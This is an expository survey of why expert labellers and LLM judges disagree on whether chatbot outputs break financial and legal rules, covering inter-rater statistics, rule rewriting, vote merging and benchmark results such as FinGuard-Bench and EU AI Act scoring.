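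The players could have agreed quite well on most individual questions, as Hart would expect, even though this result seems to support Fuller. Matching somebody on every question is a demanding test. If a game had 20 questions and each player independently had a 90% chance of giving the majority answer to each, only about 12% of players would give it to all 20.

### Four ways to disagree about one answer

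Suppose the chatbot tells the 68-year-old retiree in Alabama, "At your age, a fixed annuity would be a suitable place for most of your $150,000." Labellers could judge this under Alabama's annuity rule, or under a simpler rule that forbids "specific financial advice" but allows general discussion of investments. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted the simpler rule from the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude.

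Some of the words are vague. The answer names a type of product and addresses one customer, but it doesn't name a company or a contract, so labellers may differ on whether it is "specific". "Suitable" is harder to apply because it is both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has a blurred boundary. "Suitable" could mean that the annuity meets the retiree's needs, or that no cheaper product would meet them as well. A rubric can specify which meaning applies, but labellers would still have to decide how well the product must meet the needs. "Misleading" is similar, since it may cover only false statements or also true ones that leave a false impression.

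The second problem is an unstated threshold. Both labellers may accept that a retiree needs some money that is easy to access, and that an annuity shouldn't use too much of the savings. If one sets the limit at half and the other at 80%, they will label "most of your $150,000" differently. A number in the rubric would end this disagreement, because the share of savings is easy to measure. But the evaluator would be choosing that number, and the insurance commissioner might not accept it.

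Labellers who read the rule the same way can still disagree when the test case leaves out facts. The advice may be reasonable if the retiree has another $500,000 in the bank, but it probably isn't if the $150,000 is all they have. The evaluator has to add the retiree's finances to the test case, tell labellers what to assume, or let them answer that they can't decide, because rewriting the rule doesn't supply the missing facts.

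Finally, rules have exceptions and can conflict. The chatbot's answer is partly a general remark about annuities and age, which the simpler rule permits, and partly a suggestion about one person's money, which it forbids. A labeller who reads the exception broadly will pass the answer. The firm may also require its chatbot to answer customers' questions directly. When a customer asks for a recommendation, the chatbot can't follow both that instruction and the ban on personal recommendations, so the label depends on which takes priority.

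Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the others. Even if an evaluator defined "suitable", capped the annuity at half the customer's savings and supplied a full list of assets, two labellers could still disagree about the exception for general discussion.

### Disputed passages in French court decisions

Similar problems appear in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of French court decisions. Its annotators read a short passage from a decision alongside an article of the French Civil Code, and decided whether the court had applied the article without citing it. They didn't have to decide whether a person or company had broken the law, but they did have to connect a legal rule to a set of facts, as a violation labeller must.

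Two legally trained annotators labelled all 1,015 pairs of passage and article. They agreed on 66.6%, with a kappa of 0.33. One answered yes to 50% of the pairs and the other to 67%. A third legally trained annotator decided the 339 disputed pairs.

The low agreement partly reflects how Floro and colleagues chose the pairs. They used o3, an OpenAI model, as a filter and kept only pairs in which o3 thought the court had applied the article. This left out the obvious negatives. When the same two annotators labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, they agreed on 98. (Kappa for those 100 pairs is still 0, because one annotator never answered yes.)

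| Third annotator's decision on the disputed pairs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No: the passage only states facts or a party's claims | 147 | 43.4% |
| No: a special set of rules applies instead | 61 | 18.0% |
| No: other reasons | 106 | 31.3% |
| Yes: the court applied the article | 25 | 7.4% |

The largest group concerns the boundary between stating facts and applying law. Article 1219 lets one party to a contract withhold performance if the other's failure is "sufficiently serious". In one disputed passage, a court wrote that a company had not been shown to be permanently without electricity, so its "total exception of non-performance" was not justified. One annotator didn't think the court had applied the article. Another read the passage as a decision that the failure was not serious enough, and the third agreed. Because the article doesn't define "sufficiently serious", a court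 can apply the threshold in a sentence that looks like a finding of fact.

Disputes about special rules resemble the problem of exceptions. Another court described a copy of a credit offer as only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that also appears in Article 1361 of the Civil Code. One annotator thought the court was applying the article. The other pointed out that consumer credit has its own rules of proof in a different code. The third annotator again cast the deciding vote, this time for no. A labeller can make the same mistake with an annuity if a securities rule governs the sale and uses similar words.

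Floro and colleagues then compared models' errors with the annotators' disputes. Their best system, which combined four language models, wrongly answered yes to 66 pairs, and 45 of these (68%) were disputed. Disputed pairs also made up 314 of the 565 negatives, the pairs whose final label was no (56%), so error rates are a fairer comparison. The system's error rate was 14.3% on disputed negatives and 8.4% on the rest. Seven of the nine individual classifiers also had significantly higher error rates on the disputed negatives.

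The study's title is broader than this finding. If we also count the cases where the system wrongly answered no, the published totals imply that it was right on 79% to 87% of disputed pairs, but on only 71% to 75% of undisputed ones. Nearly all of the disputed pairs were ultimately labelled negative, and the system was much better at recognising negatives than positives. The narrower finding still matters for violation labels, because a false yes corresponds to flagging a compliant output. The system's confidence was a worse guide to its accuracy on disputed pairs, with an average calibration error of 0.30 compared with 0.15 on undisputed ones. An evaluator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to a lawyer would probably miss some of the disputed cases.

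### Three model judges and OpenAI's specification

Model judges also disagree when they share the same long, detailed rulebook. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, using OpenAI's model specification, a public document describing how the company's models should behave. They used language models to write hundreds of thousands of user requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They collected answers from five OpenAI models, which Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged. Each judge received the whole specification, the request and an answer, reasoned about possible violations, and labelled the answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

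Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the roughly 52% agreement expected by chance at these flag rates, was 0.42. Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement, because the figures imply that o3 flagged about 19% of the answers that Claude considered compliant.

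In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed about an answer that lacked a financial disclaimer. A user asked, for educational purposes, for a full breakdown of how a bank assesses loan applications. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's confidential method and gave a simplified example instead. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the answer compliant because the example was educational and revealed nothing confidential. o3 classed the answer as financial advice and found that it violated the section on regulated advice, because the model didn't say it wasn't a licensed professional or suggest consulting one.

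The judges differed on whether an educational example counts as financial advice and so needs a disclaimer. Alabama's annuity rule excludes general educational information, so Claude's reading would seem more natural under that rule. But the specification has a different purpose, and o3's reading is at least arguable. The specification could settle this case and many like it by stating whether educational examples need a disclaimer.

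In another case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the resulting plan because it contained no false statements, while Claude objected to the omission of two well-established theories. Labellers face the same choice when a chatbot describes an annuity's guaranteed income accurately but leaves out the charge for early withdrawal. Whether that answer is "misleading" depends on whether the rule covers omissions.

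The specification's rules sometimes seem to conflict. Models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, so any answer to a request with both legitimate and harmful uses can look like a violation. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models failed. According to the majority of the three judges, all five failed on 0.7% of the requests where the models behaved most alike and 9.7% of those where they differed most. They see this as a sign of faults in the specification, although requests that divide the models may be harder to answer well. The choice of judge matters at least as much, since the 9.7% rises to 49.4% if a flag from any one judge is enough.

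The kappa of 0.42 probably understates how well these judges would agree on ordinary conversations, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult. They checked the disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the specification rather than to oversights. Their evidence includes the judges' written reasons, which may not fully reflect how a model reached its verdict.

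### Constraining the reading

If the wording causes the disagreement, an evaluator can tell judges how to read the rule or can rewrite it. He et al. tested both approaches. They borrowed the first from courts, which use established principles of interpretation, and the second from agencies, which issue detailed regulations to clarify vague statutes.

They turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into rules of the form "Your response must...". For test cases they used 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families decided whether each response complied. He and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is

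$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of judges who answer yes. Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

In a first run on 1,000 of the conversations, 20 of the 56 rules had at least one judge dissenting in more than half of the conversations. The judges split most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so the judges probably differed on whether a response that doesn't mention it can comply.

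He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and gave the judges one of twelve reading instructions, mostly adapted from a legal handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One instruction told judges to follow a rule's plain words and ignore its purpose, and another told them to follow the purpose even against the words. Others were narrower, such as one to treat anything missing from a list as deliberately excluded.

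| The response must... | Entropy with no instruction | Lowest entropy with an instruction | Instruction that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat lists as complete |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word some effect |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat lists as complete |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the purpose, or reconcile all parts |
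| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Reconcile all parts |

Instructions usually reduced disagreement, but no single instruction worked best for every rule. The instruction to treat lists as complete helped most with two rules and made no difference to the rule on caution. The instruction to follow a rule's purpose slightly increased disagreement about human control, from 0.64 to 0.66. Many verdicts remained split even in the best results. An evaluator would therefore have to test instructions on each rule separately, and the instruction that produces the most agreement may not be the one a court would use.

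Where the plain-words and purpose instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models tended to use the broader, purpose-based reading when given neither instruction, although this varied between rules. People who give a model a financial rule without saying how to interpret it may therefore get a broad reading they didn't choose.

### Rewriting the rule

For the rewriting experiment, He and colleagues turned a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, into twelve "interpreters" by giving it each reading instruction in turn. They picked the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. For each rule, they drew separate training and development sets of 20 conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning at least four of the twelve verdicts went against the majority.

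A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, revised the rules in two ways. In the first, the researchers gave it a rule and three difficult conversations, and it proposed ten new versions. They kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping once the improvement fell below 0.01. In the second, they trained the model by reinforcement learning. The reward gave 80% of the weight to agreement among the interpreters and 20% to textual similarity to the original rule, to encourage small edits.

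They tested the revised rules on the 5,000 conversations, which they had kept out of the rewriting process. Seven people also judged whether each revision substantially changed the rule's meaning. These are the best revisions that a majority of them accepted:

| Original: the response must... | Revised: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
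| respect privacy, property and other rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and expression | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

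Disagreement fell by 72% to 95%. The first revision, which replaced a duty to oppose torture with a ban on promoting it, suggests how. A soup recipe does neither, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the new one. The new rule is easier to apply, but it also requires less. Most of the seven people thought the revision kept the original meaning, but a lawyer would normally treat the two rules as different obligations.

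The people accepted only one of the five rules that the first method produced. That method turned the rule on long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include an original "song or rhyme" promoting safety. Reinforcement learning did better. When He and colleagues trained the model on all five rules together, a majority accepted every revision. The similarity reward helps only up to a point, because adding "not" to a sentence changes only a few characters but reverses its meaning.

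Low entropy can't show that a revision is right. A rule that every response broke, or that none could break, would score a perfect 0. The experiment measured agreement only among twelve readings by one model, so it doesn't show whether two lawyers, or two different models, would agree more under the new wording. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent readings may not match what the rule-maker intended.

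In regulated fields, an evaluator can rewrite the rubric but not the law. If the rubric replaces Alabama's "reasonable basis" standard with a limit of half the customer's savings, labellers may agree almost perfectly on which answers exceed it, but an answer that passes could still violate Alabama's rule.

### What a single reading hides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to trying to remove disagreement. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model applies just one, without the argument and public justification that people would normally go through. For example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check its library for books depicting "sex acts". A yes or no answer about the Bible hides that it is a borderline case.

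Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this to He and colleagues' work. They argue that when judges disagree about whether a response serves humanity's benefit, the disagreement reflects moral positions that reasonable people hold, and that treating it as noise lets a model or whoever wrote the instruction choose between those positions. Perfect agreement wouldn't remove the problem and might make it worse, by suggesting that only one reading was possible.

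The objection is convincing for a phrase like "humanity's benefit", because no court or agency has the authority to say what it requires of a chatbot. It is weaker when an authority has already chosen an interpretation. For example, a rubric that adopts the California Attorney General's reading of "sale" in the state's privacy law follows an official decision. Many rules for chatbots fall between these two cases, including the UK's boundary between guidance and regulated advice. A regulator may eventually settle what such a rule means, but until then the evaluator has to choose an interpretation.

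Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful. A compliance officer deciding whether to release a chatbot also can't wait for every contested word to be resolved. Choosing one reading therefore seems justified as long as the evaluator states it and keeps track of the labels that depend on it. Higher agreement alone is a poor reason to prefer one wording of a legal rule over another.

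To help with this record, an evaluator could use He and colleagues' reading instructions to label each output once under the plain words of the rule and once under its purpose. If 20 of 100 outputs break the rule on both readings and 15 more break it only on the broader one, the violation rate is 20% or 35%, depending on a legal question that labeling can't settle. Rewriting the rule until the judges agreed could produce either figure and would hide the 15 outputs that most need a lawyer's attention. The check need not take much work, since three or four of the twelve instructions captured most of the disagreement in their tests.

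Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar system for content moderation, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy and sends cases with inconsistent verdicts to the policy's writers. Such a system finds disagreements between human readers only when the models' verdicts also differ. If its models all tend to read rules broadly, as all five of He and colleagues' models did, they may unanimously flag an answer about annuities that a lawyer who reads the rule narrowly would pass.

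## How expert disagreement becomes one reference label

To score a judge, an evaluator normally needs one label for each output, even when the experts disagree. The rule for merging their votes can greatly change how many outputs count as violations. In Korre and colleagues' study of hate speech, 20 of the 100 tweets would be violations under Greek law by majority vote, four if the raters had to be unanimous, and 52 if any one rater could flag a tweet.

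### Ways of merging votes

A majority vote keeps the most common label but not how many raters disagreed with it. At least one rater dissented on 16 of those 20 tweets, but if a benchmark published only the majority label, readers could not tell those 16 from the four that were unanimous.

For graded scores, evaluators can take the median, which one extreme rater can't move far. This helps when somebody misreads a document, but not when the extreme rater is the only one who noticed a problem. The credit-scoring excerpt that Marino and colleagues' annotators scored 1, 5 and 5 has a median of 5, the same as if all three had been confident that it complied.

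A senior arbiter can settle disputes, but the result depends heavily on who the arbiter is. In Floro and colleagues' study of French court decisions, the third annotator answered "no" to nearly all of the passages on which the first two disagreed, so the final share of positives was 44%. Other arbiters could have produced anything from 42% to 75%. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an arbiter's label is just one more expert's opinion. That seems right unless the arbiter has authority over the rule.

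Discussion lets experts correct slips and explain their assumptions. But experts can also give in because a colleague is senior or stubborn, and the final label doesn't show why they agreed.

Statistical methods weight the votes instead. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a 1979 method that estimates the true labels and each labeller's reliability together. In simplified form, it starts from the majority labels, gives more weight to labellers who match them, recalculates the labels and repeats until the labels stop changing. A later method, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is. But these methods infer reliability from the votes, so they will probably give less weight to an expert who is often the only one who is right. That could have happened to the criminal-law specialist in the hate-speech study.

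### FinGuard-Bench's expert labels

For FinGuard-Bench, a benchmark of Chinese financial compliance, Dou and colleagues had three financial experts independently label 1,050 pairs of queries and responses, 30 for each of 35 kinds of violation. Their initial agreement was 86.9%. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and dropped 30 pairs that they still couldn't agree on, which left 1,020.

The 108 and the 30 add up to 138, or 13.1% of the original pairs, so 86.9% is probably the share on which all three experts agreed before discussion. If so, the experts initially disagreed on about one in ten of the published pairs. The final labels don't show which ones, so a user can't tell from them alone whether a judge fails mainly on contested cases.

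Before the experts reviewed each response, several Qwen models had voted on it, and the guidelines asked the experts to confirm or revise the existing labels. This saves time, but three people who see the same suggested answer aren't fully independent. If their errors had been independent and equally common, unanimity on 86.9% of pairs would imply that each expert was right about 95% of the time. But they could have reached the same level of agreement by approving the same wrong suggestions.

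The guidelines also settled some questions in advance. For example, a response that gives specific steps for a financial violation counts as unsafe even if it presents them as educational. A rule like this should raise agreement, but it also means the experts' consensus partly reflects the guideline writers' choice.

### Dropping the disputed items

The 30 dropped pairs seem to have come disproportionately from a few topics. The published category sizes imply that corruption and benefit transfer lost 8 of its 90 pairs and account and payment violations lost 6 of 90, while credit violations lost only 1 of 150. These counts are approximate because the experts could also change a pair's category. Judges particularly need testing on corruption, the topic that lost the most pairs, because Dou and colleagues say such cases require judgment about intent and context, and their own guard model had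 its lowest query score there.

Removing the 30 disputed pairs left to an arbiter can't change a score much. Suppose a judge matches the reference label on 90% of the 912 undisputed pairs and 60% of the 138 that the experts initially disputed. Its accuracy is 86.1% on all 1,050 pairs and 86.8% without the 30. If the evaluator drops all 138, accuracy rises to 90%.

Stricter agreement filters can raise a model's measured accuracy. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3 Sonnet to decide how one sentence relates logically to another, on items that five people had already labelled. In one collection, the model matched the human majority on 82% of all items, 89% of those where all five people agreed, and 61% of those where at most three did. Keeping only the unanimous items would have removed 42% of the collection and raised the model's score by seven percentage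 points. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators agreed fully on only about a quarter of the items, and the model judge's performance also rose with human agreement.

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 14,450 criteria for scoring financial research reports. They kept a criterion only if three model judges agreed on whether each of ten reports met it, which left 25.5% of the pool. Disagreement on a single report was enough to remove a criterion, so the low survival rate doesn't mean that the judges usually disagreed. Criteria about a report's insight were the least stable when the same model judged them repeatedly, so a filter like this probably favours simpler checks. A second filter removed criteria for which the judges' majority answer was the same for all ten reports, which left 2,600, or 18% of the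 original pool. Luan and colleagues call these criteria "gold" because they are reproducible and distinguish between reports, but say that this doesn't prove every one correct.

A benchmark that leaves out answers experts disagree about is easier than the work it represents. A bank still has to decide what to do with those answers, and they are probably overrepresented among the ones its lawyers see. Unanimous labels can also be wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), 37.9% of the samples that labellers unanimously marked "consistent" were inconsistent according to the reference labels. The paper attributes this to inattention, which should be less common among compliance experts.

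### How label errors distort a judge's score

Merging votes can produce better labels than any one expert would. Suppose three experts are each right 85% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 \approx 0.94$$

Five such experts would reach 97%. Now suppose the rubric leads all of them to the wrong label on 10% of outputs, and their errors on the rest are independent, with each expert still right 85% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right only 89% of the time, and adding experts can't raise that above 90%. If the experts share every error, the majority is no more accurate than one of them.

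The remaining label errors affect the judge's score. On a yes-or-no question, a judge matches the reference label when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the labels are right 94% of the time and the errors are independent, the judge matches the labels 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 85.2% of the time. A perfect judge would score 94% against the same labels.

Shared errors push the score up. If $e_J$ and $e_R$ are the error rates of the judge and the reference labels, and $s$ is the share of outputs on which both are wrong, then

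$$\text{measured accuracy} = 1 - e_J - e_R + 2s$$

The judge in this table is right 90% of the time in every row:

| Outputs on which judge and label are both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 0.6% (independent errors) | 85.2% |
| 3% (half of the label errors) | 90% |
| 6% (all of the label errors) | 96% |

This can also reverse the ranking of two judges. A judge that is right 92% of the time, with errors independent of the experts', would score 87%. One that is right only 88% of the time but shares most of the experts' mistakes could score 92%.

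Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that a judge's measured score is a lower bound on its true accuracy when, on items where the reference label is wrong, the judge is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the reference's error. For a yes-or-no label, the judge must share fewer than half of the reference's errors, as in the 3% row of the table.

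Nobody can check this condition without knowing the true labels. There is some reason to doubt it for FinGuard-Bench, because Dou and colleagues trained their guard model on data from the same pipeline that suggested labels to the experts. If the experts left a mistaken suggestion in place, the guard model may have learned the same mistake and been scored as correct for repeating it.

### When more than one label is acceptable

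The arithmetic so far assumes that each output has one right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reject this assumption for many items. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single expert considers both "violation" and "compliant" reasonable, depending on how the expert interprets the instructions. Most evaluators use forced choice, which makes the expert pick one label. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every label the expert considers reasonable.

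Suppose 60 of 100 experts choose "violation" for the chatbot's annuity advice and 40 choose "compliant". Each expert may have considered only the chosen label defensible, or all 100 may have found both labels defensible and happened to split 60–40. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes can't reveal which labels each rater considered reasonable unless the task tells raters how to choose when both seem reasonable. One solution is to add a "maybe" option for outputs where both answers are reasonable.

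The difference can change decisions based on the labels. If 30% of the experts who chose "compliant" would also have accepted "violation", then 72 of the 100 consider "violation" reasonable. A firm that blocks an answer when at least 70% of experts would accept that label should block this one, but it would release the answer if it relied on the forced-choice votes.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. Mistral Small, in one comparison of eight judges on toxic comments, ranked first by response sets but second-worst by forced choice. The rankings changed because people and models resolve the same uncertainty differently when they have to pick one label.

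Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced-choice ratings, so they simulated the human response sets in these experiments under a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The 31% is the worst case, and none of the tasks was about regulatory compliance. The experiments show that forced choice can badly mislead an evaluator, but they don't measure how often that would happen with lawyers' ratings.

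Labellers usually work before any court ruling, when an expert who marks both labels gives more information than one who picks almost at random. A lawyer might still object that a court hearing the annuity case would have to rule one way or the other, but I find the practical objections more serious. A "maybe" option lets a tired labeller avoid deciding, and response sets may take more effort to collect. The evaluator may not need many response sets, though. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct the rest almost as well as a complete collection.

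Guerdan and colleagues let whoever uses the judge decide how to count an output that experts mark both ways. A firm screening live answers might block such outputs, while a researcher counting clear breaches might leave them out of the total.

### When models agree with experts more than experts do

Luan and colleagues also compared their three model judges with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, on 4,052 decisions about whether a report met a criterion. Mean kappa was 0.694 between a model and an analyst and 0.622 between two analysts. Luan and colleagues conclude that models can replace experts for large-scale screening of criteria, but they don't claim that models can do so everywhere.

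The models' higher average agreement could mean that they were more accurate than the analysts, but one unusual analyst could also produce it. Suppose analysts A and B agree on 90% of items and each agrees with C on 75%. The analysts' average agreement is then 80%. A model that agrees with A and B on 90% of items and with C on 75% averages 85%, because C is in only one of the model's three pairs but two of the analysts' three. The model looks better than the analysts, although it is no more typical than A or B.

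When human raters rarely agree, models can also match or exceed human agreement more easily. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), kappa between human raters was 0.17, and one annotator used the label "answered" far more often than the others. Every model's kappa with the expert was slightly above 0.17. Two leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so an evaluator who checked only whether models agreed with each other would have greatly overestimated their reliability.

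A judge also gains a false advantage when its agreement with merged labels is compared with the agreement between individual experts. If three experts and a judge are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, any two of them agree on 74.5% of outputs, but the judge agrees with the experts' majority on 81%. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a case where judges seemed to beat the human level only because of such a mismatch. Luan and colleagues avoided it by comparing individuals in both cases.

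The published counts suggest that models agree with analysts one to three percentage points more often than analysts agree with each other, rather than nearly four points as reported. The analysts were unanimous on 3,112 items. Every other item with three yes-or-no votes must be a 2–1 split, in which one of the three pairs of analysts agrees. Pairs of analysts should therefore have agreed on 84.5% of items, but the reported figure is 81.1%. The same counts imply that models and analysts agreed on 85% to 87% of items, compared with a reported 84.8%. Missing votes might explain the discrepancy.

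Separating the items by how far the experts agreed is more informative. Elangovan and colleagues (2026) compared models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. Where the original five were unanimous, the three were right 95% of the time on average. Where the five had split 3–2, the three were right 63% of the time, not far above chance. In judging whether an X-ray showed a support device, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by more than 22 points of F-score on the unanimous cases. On the 3–2 splits, all four models tested did slightly better than the radiologists.

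Luan and colleagues report 98.7% agreement between analysts and models on items where each group was unanimous, but that figure excludes every item on which the models disagreed. Across all 3,112 items on which the three experienced analysts were unanimous, all three models gave the analysts' answer 91% of the time, and at least one model gave a different answer on the other 9%.

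## How closely model judges match experts on regulated content

The analysts and models in that comparison were checking the quality of research reports, not whether the reports complied with a law. In tests of whether something breaks a rule, model judges have sometimes matched nearly all of the reference labels and sometimes missed most of the violations. The choice of model explains part of this range. Much of the rest depends on the kind of rule, the information in the prompt and how researchers measured agreement.

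### What a judge reads and returns

A model judge's prompt contains the material to judge, instructions on how to answer, and usually the rule. Marino and colleagues gave each model one article of the EU AI Act, a description of a fictional system and an excerpt from its documentation. The model returned a score from 1 to 5 with a written justification. The human annotators could look things up online, while the models had only the prompt and their training. Other model judges return a yes or no, sometimes with the name of the rule broken.

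Evaluators use three types of judge. The simplest is a general model, such as GPT-5.1, that is given the rule in its prompt, so an evaluator can switch from Alabama's annuity rule to another state's by replacing the text. The second type, a guard model, is often small and cheap to run, but it relies on the general harm categories it was trained on and may never be given the rule. The third type is trained on the regulation itself. Its developers turn legal documents into a large set of labelled examples and train the model to reproduce the labels. This model can also be small, but it may need retraining when the law changes.

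### Ten models and the EU AI Act

Marino and colleagues compared ten general models with the median of three experts' scores on each of their 120 excerpts. They used a weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of excerpts that the model scored $i$ and the median expert scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares each difference, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

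| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 0.600 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 | 0.625 |
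| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 | 0.658 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 | 0.692 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

Bias is the model's average score minus the experts', so a positive number means the model was more lenient. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 113 of the 120 excerpts within one point of the experts' median. Its average error implies that it matched the median exactly on at least 72. This is close agreement, but a one-point difference can change a violation label. If a 2 counts as a violation and a 3 as compliant, a model that gives a 3 where the experts gave a 2 misses a violation. Weighted kappa penalises that error only a sixteenth as much as confusing a 1 with a 5.

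The kappa of 0.863 measures Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts' median, while the alpha of 0.651 measures agreement among individual experts. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that the model was better than an expert.

Nearly all of o3 mini's errors were lenient. It scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7% lower, although Marino and colleagues had written the prompts to discourage flattery and automatic agreement. The published averages imply that its lenient scores were 1.4 points too high on average. A company that relied on this model would seldom get a false alarm but might put a non-compliant system on the market.

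GPT-4o was also lenient, but it ranked the excerpts in nearly the same order as the experts, with the second-highest rank correlation of the ten. Marino and colleagues then prompted it for "harsh" and "critical" responses, which reduced its bias but worsened its kappa, rank correlation and average error. Lowering every score by the same amount would have left the order of the excerpts almost unchanged, so the instruction must also have changed which excerpts the model rated as more compliant than others.

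### Three types of judge on Chinese financial rules

Dou and colleagues tested all three types of judge on FinGuard-Bench. They report F1, the form of F-score that gives equal weight to precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The table gives it on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row, calculated from the share of unsafe items, shows the F1 a judge would get by flagging everything.

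| Judge | Type | F1 on responses | F1 on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | Trained on the regulation | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | Guard model | 73.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | General model | 64.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General model | 64.1 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | General model | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| PolyGuard | Guard model | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General model | 33.7 | 33.6 |
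| NemoGuard | Guard model | 29.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 28.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | Guard model | 19.4 | 11.2 |
| Flagging everything | None | 47.2 | 84.4 |

Six of the eleven F1 scores for responses are lower than a judge would get by flagging everything, and for queries only FinGuard beats that baseline. F1 gives no credit for passing compliant outputs, so a judge that flags everything, including every lawful answer, can score well when violations are common. Scores far below the baseline also mean that the weakest judges missed many violations. Llama Guard 3, which scored 28.9, must have missed between 45% and 83% of the unsafe responses.

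GPT-5.1's score of 64 is harder to interpret because judges that make very different errors could get it. One judge might find every violation but be right on only 47% of its flags, so a compliance team would review more false alarms than real violations. Another might raise no false alarms but find only 47% of the violations, letting the rest through.

Dou and colleagues attribute the guard models' low scores to the mismatch between general harm categories and financial rules. The guard models also received less information, because they used their own standard formats, while the prompt for the general models and FinGuard listed the financial violations to look for.

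A model's strictness setting also affects its score. Qwen3Guard's two settings differ only in how they treat content the model labels controversial, but its F1 on responses was 19 with the loose setting and 73 with the strict one. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.1 and FinGuard. An evaluator who tried only the loose setting would have concluded that the model was nearly useless for this task.

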